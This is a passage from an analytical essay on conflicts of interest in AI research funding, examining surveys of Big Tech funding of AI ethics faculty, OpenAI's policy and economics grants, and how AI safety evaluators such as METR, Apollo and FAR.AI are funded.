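| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The brothers concluded that 58% of AI ethics faculty were "looking to Big Tech for money". But they had no funding information for 16 of the 49 faculty members. The share was 39% if none of those 16 had company grants, and 71% if all of them did.

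The rate for AI ethics faculty was the same as for AI faculty in general, so the survey gives no sign that companies singled out people who wrote about ethics. They funded many AI researchers, some of whom also wrote about ethics. This could still matter, because a professor who depends on a company's money for technical work may hesitate to criticize it elsewhere. But that concern is different from the one about Google's policy program, in which the company looked for authors on subjects that regulators were investigating.

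The survey defined funding even more broadly than the Project defined direct funding, because the brothers also counted grants that came after a professor's work on ethics. A professor who wrote one paper on fairness in 2016 and won a Google award for computer graphics in 2019 would count as funded.

The brothers also tried a wider measure, which added company support during graduate school or a postdoctoral position and any past job, internship or consulting work. On that measure, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with enough information had a tie, as did 125 of 148 computer scientists overall (84%). Nearly everyone meets it, so we can't use it to tell independent researchers from compromised ones. Mohamed Abdalla would meet it himself, since he disclosed a past internship at Google, yet he criticized the company.

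The brothers also did a smaller count of opinion and perspective articles in Nature and Science. They found 17 on AI's effects on society, and ten of these had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to a company on their list. They did not compare the conclusions of those ten with those of the other seven. The faculty survey has the same gap, because it recorded who had received money but not what they wrote.

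### How researchers responded

Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported for the New Statesman that some researchers welcomed the comparison, but academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Mohamed Abdalla answered that events had turned a theoretical paper into a practical one. In the months after the brothers posted it, a leaked document showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" against European competition rules. Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, said the company had fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress her research on language technology.

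The leaked plan directly supports the brothers' fourth purpose. Gebru's dispute concerned an employee, so it is weaker evidence about grants to universities. It is odd to call the paper "conspiratorial" when its authors said they could not prove intent and thought most academics meant well. The word fits the paper's tobacco comparison better than its argument about incentives.

The brothers proposed that researchers disclose all their funding and that anyone who studies technology's effects on society be financially independent of tech companies. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that academics were unlikely to act individually, because the first to do so would lose the money. He suggested a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but he was not optimistic because he expected senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry to resist it.

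Later critics cited the Abdallas instead of the report. Young and colleagues wrote that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments had received company funding. That overstates the Abdallas' result, which was 58% of professors whose funding was known, and one of the four departments they studied is in Canada.

Their own case study, of Pymetrics, is more useful. Pymetrics sells software for screening job applicants. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product, and it set the criteria for the audit. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The researchers found that the software met the "four-fifths" standard in American employment guidelines, which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently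 audited".

The published paper disclosed the funding, the company authors and the limits on the audit. The Project's method would have counted the funding as acknowledged, but the company had still chosen the question. Young and colleagues accepted that a more independent audit might have reached the same result, though they doubted that the authors would have submitted an unfavorable result. They concluded that computer science needs measures beyond disclosure by individual authors, including a registry of research funding for the whole field. They also disclosed that they knew the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

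### Patterns of influence in the news

The most recent version of the argument covers much more than research funding. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 ways in which AI companies may bend regulation toward their own interests. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin with partners at Edinburgh and elsewhere, included lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials and paying for research. They cited both the Abdallas and Young and colleagues, but not *Google Academics Inc.*

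The Abdallas said in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that they could not prove intent on the part of technology companies. Birhane and colleagues left out this caution when they wrote that industry funding "deliberately shapes scientific conclusions" and cited the paper first among seven works. Several of the others concern tobacco and chemicals, where there is good evidence of intent.

To test the list, the team coded 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. The team found 249 instances of the patterns.

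Before the discussion, the two coders had chosen exactly the same patterns for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. Discussion can correct oversights, but with so little initial agreement, another team might well have reached a different total.

The choice of articles also strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the movement of people between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. These percentages depend on what journalists reported and which articles the team selected, so the low Reuters figure doesn't show that AI companies rarely lobby.

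News articles can show that a practice occurs and how companies defend it. For example, 16 of the 100 articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But a company can make that argument in public without capturing regulators, and finding out whether regulators gave in would require tracking how the rules changed. Birhane and colleagues said they had not measured how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers said they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, but that one "certainly seems to hint" at the other.

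News coverage is an especially poor source on research funding. A reporter at a summit can see executives argue against a law, but can't see a grant letter or a company's comments on a professor's draft. In Google's case, these documents became public because reporters requested the emails of professors at public universities.

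## Does the precedent fit what AI companies fund today?

AI companies now publish some of the facts that reporters in Google's case had to find in professors' emails. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, a post from August 17, 2026, names 14 organizations whose projects the company will fund, including the Tax Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. OpenAI will pay $1 million in total, an average of about $71,000 a project, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The average cash payment falls within the range of $20,000 to $150,000 that Google paid for each paper it funded, according to Deven Desai.

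Google reportedly drew up wish lists of papers and then looked for authors, while OpenAI published a call and let applicants propose their own projects. More than 400 applied. OpenAI said it wanted them to challenge its ideas as well as build on them. But the call followed from its own policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and it chose roughly one applicant in 30. The Tax Foundation will assess how governments could raise revenue as AI spreads, and the Abundance Institute will study how states can add power plants and transmission lines for data centers. OpenAI has a stake in both subjects. Like Google, it could tilt the debate just by choosing whom to fund. It did not say whether it will see drafts before publication.

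OpenAI was more specific about its role in economic research. In a June request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offered economists $25,000 each, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, which comes to $70,000 for a six-month project. It also offered them data on how people use its products, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI promised the economists independence in study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and "coordinate external communication or publication through the agreed OpenAI review path".

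OpenAI gave four reasons for this review: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is hard to object to, but "appropriate context" is vague enough to cover a request to soften a conclusion. OpenAI did not explain in the call what happens if it and a researcher disagree, but it described the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may settle this. One of the suggested questions is whether AI makes markets more concentrated and firms more dependent on platforms, and a paper concluding that it does would be a good test of the review.

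Matias and Epps (2025) made a different complaint about OpenAI's grants for research on AI and mental health, that they were too small to produce answers. In December 2025 the company offered up to $2 million, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, they compared the size of these grants with the median research grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. They used "grantwashing" to mean that a company pays for weak studies, withholds the data that would make them stronger, and gets credit for acting responsibly.

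Their point about data is stronger than their point about money. They wrote that such studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, but $100,000 can pay for a decent survey. If OpenAI keeps its records to itself, though, outsiders can't find out how often distressed people turn to ChatGPT, however large their grant. The economics program shows that OpenAI can share usage data with outsiders when it wants to, but even there it ruled out sharing conversations, which mental health researchers would probably need most.

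### One grant and five papers

Even when a company announces a grant, readers of the grantee's later papers may not learn of it. Suppose a scholar receives a policy grant from an AI company in 2026 and discloses it in the paper it funded, published that year. She publishes four more papers on AI policy, in 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2031, and mentions the grant in none of them. Whether those four papers count as failures to disclose depends on the standard used.

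| Which papers count as funded? | Funded | Undisclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the paper that the grant paid for | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Papers within three years of the grant | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Every paper from the grant onward, as in *Google Academics Inc.* | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Nature uses a three-year limit for competing interests, PNAS four years and Science five, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). A time limit seems sensible, because readers of the 2031 paper have much less reason to want to know about the grant than readers of the 2027 paper.

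OpenAI's policy grants went to organizations, which makes the number of papers counted as funded even more sensitive to the counting rule. Suppose an economist at the American Enterprise Institute writes about AI and jobs but has no part in the institute's OpenAI project. The Google Transparency Project would have counted that paper as indirectly funded, although OpenAI's $71,000 grant is probably a tiny part of the institute's budget.

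### Who pays the people who test AI models?

Grants for safety research are larger. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023, as did several charities and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together received more than $5 million. That is an average of more than $450,000 a project, over six times the average cash grant in OpenAI's policy program.

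An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the grantees. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, has managed the fund since.

Other safety groups rely on philanthropists, some of whom have ties to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, traced several of these ties. The field's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades AI companies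 on safety and consistently ranks Anthropic first.

The article documented relationships but acknowledged that it had found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced grants. SaferAI also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which we would not expect if it were simply doing its funder a favor. The article's figures should also be used with care, because it gave $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

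There is better evidence that the funding is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a nonprofit that studies AI trends and builds tests for models. Coefficient Giving provided about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million listed, or 96%. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which companies report how they tested a model. The companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few funders supported the outside evaluators more often than chance would explain, and in some cases a developer funded evaluators who helped evaluate its own models.

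*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also went too far in claiming that "no mechanism exists" to stop Karnofsky's role from affecting grants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose family, close friends, mentors and former employers, and its lawyers can demand an independent reviewer or a recusal. But the published summary does not mention companies that a grantee evaluates. If a friend of Karnofsky handled a grant to a group that tests Anthropic's models, the policy would help only if someone treated Anthropic as an interested party.

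The evaluators disagree about whether to take money from AI companies. METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free model access. Apollo Research generally charges its clients market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, explained in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies to avoid subsidizing them. It caps revenue from AI developers at 10% of its total.

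Evaluators have a good reason to charge, because if they work for free, charitable donors pay for tests that a very rich company needs before it can sell a product. But a paying client can take its business elsewhere after an unwelcome result, even if the contract never mentions results. FAR.AI's cap limits how much it could lose if a client left.

These policies are harder to apply when the money passes through a shared fund. Apollo refuses separate grants from companies it evaluates, but it appeared on the AI Safety Fund's list of grantees 15 days after publishing that rule. Apollo may have kept to its rule, since the fund is not a company, but AI developers supplied part of the money. FAR.AI, another grantee, has a stricter rule because its cap also covers charities that act on a developer's behalf. METR's donors include pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing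 Fund has recommended grants to it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* put both funders in the same funding network, but presented METR as the group that chose a different approach.

Such rules will matter more if Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the question of what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee that company. METR's ban on donations from employees of AI companies is one response, but it excludes some of the people most willing to pay for safety research.

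### Where the comparison with Google breaks down

A law professor could criticize Google's search results without Google's cooperation, but nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as voluntary, with few developers taking part and a small number of specialized evaluators. Even evaluators who are let in usually have limited access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most have had no access to a developer's live internal systems. METR can therefore refuse all funding from a company and still lose access to its models if it publishes a harsh report. OpenAI's credits create a milder dependence, because grantees who use them will design their projects around OpenAI's models.

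An Illinois law, SB 315, may slightly reduce this control. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Developers will still choose and pay the auditor, but the law sets the subject of the audit, whereas Pymetrics could set the criteria for its own.

Safety research can also embarrass the companies that pay for it. SecureBio used money from the AI Safety Fund to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, addresses whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous virology. A high score is bad publicity for a model's developer and a reason to add costly safeguards. It is hard to think of a Google policy grant as likely to produce bad news for Google. But companies need tests like this to decide whether to release models, so paying for them shows only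 limited tolerance for criticism. It would be stronger evidence of tolerance if companies renewed an evaluator's grant after its findings had delayed a product.

It is also harder to tell which conclusions an AI company would like. Google wanted the FTC to close its investigation, so a paper arguing against an antitrust case clearly favored Google. Strict safety rules could cost an AI company money, or they could help it if it already meets them and its rivals do not. The Institute for Security and Technology will use OpenAI's money to propose warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and criteria for when to respond. Those criteria might restrain OpenAI or a competitor first. Anyone counting how many funded papers favor the funder should write down the company's position on each rule before reading the papers.

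### What studies in other fields found

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would be expected to favor it. The standard checks for flawed methods did not explain the gap.

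This kind of comparison is difficult in AI policy. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out, most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. Papers on how to tax AI companies have no shared outcome to pool. Tests of AI models are more promising, because two teams with different funders can run the same test on the same model.

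*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier medical reviews and found a much larger gap between industry-funded and other research in observational studies than in randomized trials. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result in the sponsor's favor were 22 times higher with industry money. Researchers usually have more freedom to choose their data and methods in such studies. If that freedom explains the difference, AI policy papers are at greater risk of bias than safety tests with fixed scoring, because policy researchers choose nearly all of their data and methods.

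Barrios and colleagues' own experiment measured trust, which can fall whether or not the research is biased. They described research findings to economists and to 1,500 American adults, asked how much they believed each one, and then revealed a randomly chosen conflict of interest. On average, trust fell by 28%. The amount of money made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. OpenAI therefore can't expect readers to trust the research it funds just because its grants are small.

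Control over publication mattered more. Trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey, when a company had supplied the data and could review the paper before its release, but rose by 12% when the company had given up that right. The exact percentages depend on how Barrios and colleagues converted answers such as "somewhat" into numbers, but the difference between the two conditions is too large for that choice to explain.

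This result applies quite directly to OpenAI's economics program, which combines private data with a company review. OpenAI could limit the review to privacy and legal compliance. It would then lose the chance to argue about "context", but readers would have more reason to believe favorable findings about its products.

The closest evidence on disclosure comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors' ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that were recent enough to require disclosure. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the text. Their count is fairer than the one in *Google Academics Inc.* because it used the journals' own time limits. But the most common tie was past collaboration with a company's employees, so we can't conclude that companies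 had paid for half of the research.

The 49% may also be too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. Think tanks, which received most of OpenAI's policy grants, often publish their own reports, so no journal's disclosure rule applies to those reports.

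The social media study also found that ties to industry were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed what scholars studied or had supported people who already studied convenient subjects. In AI policy, a similar pattern might be plenty of funded work on how workers can adapt to new systems and very little on whether companies should release them, an imbalance that readers would miss if they only checked each paper for bias.

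AI grant programs could supply the comparison group that the Google report lacked. More than 400 people and organizations applied for OpenAI's policy grants. If OpenAI released its rankings, researchers could compare the winners' publications over the next few years with those of the applicants who narrowly missed. Both groups wanted the money, so a difference between them would be decent evidence that the grants had affected the winners' work. Fourteen winners are too few for a firm result, but several rounds of grants might be enough.

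### Should researchers take the money?

The best reason to accept AI companies' support is that they can offer things nobody else can. An economist who rejects OpenAI's terms will have to study how people use ChatGPT from surveys and other indirect evidence. Refusing money can also make hiring harder. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with AI companies for staff and that fundraising partly constrains its hiring. If the most scrupulous researchers all decline, the grants will go to people who worry less about independence.

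However, company funding also harms some researchers who never took it. Only 2% of the economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues believed that their profession discloses conflicts properly, and readers who distrust disclosure will also doubt researchers with nothing to disclose. Company funding can also make research harder to do, as Matias and Epps reported that some grieving families who blame technology firms for a death refuse to talk to scientists funded by those firms. A researcher who needs those interviews should probably turn down the grant, however generous its terms.

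For many other projects, the terms of the contract matter more than the amount of funding. Matias and Epps proposed that AI companies commit 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, far more than they offer now. But a larger budget would also give researchers more to lose by offending the funder, unless someone outside the company chose the grantees. An economist considering OpenAI's program could start by asking for something smaller, such as a clause that lets her publish over the company's objections, except where she would reveal private data.
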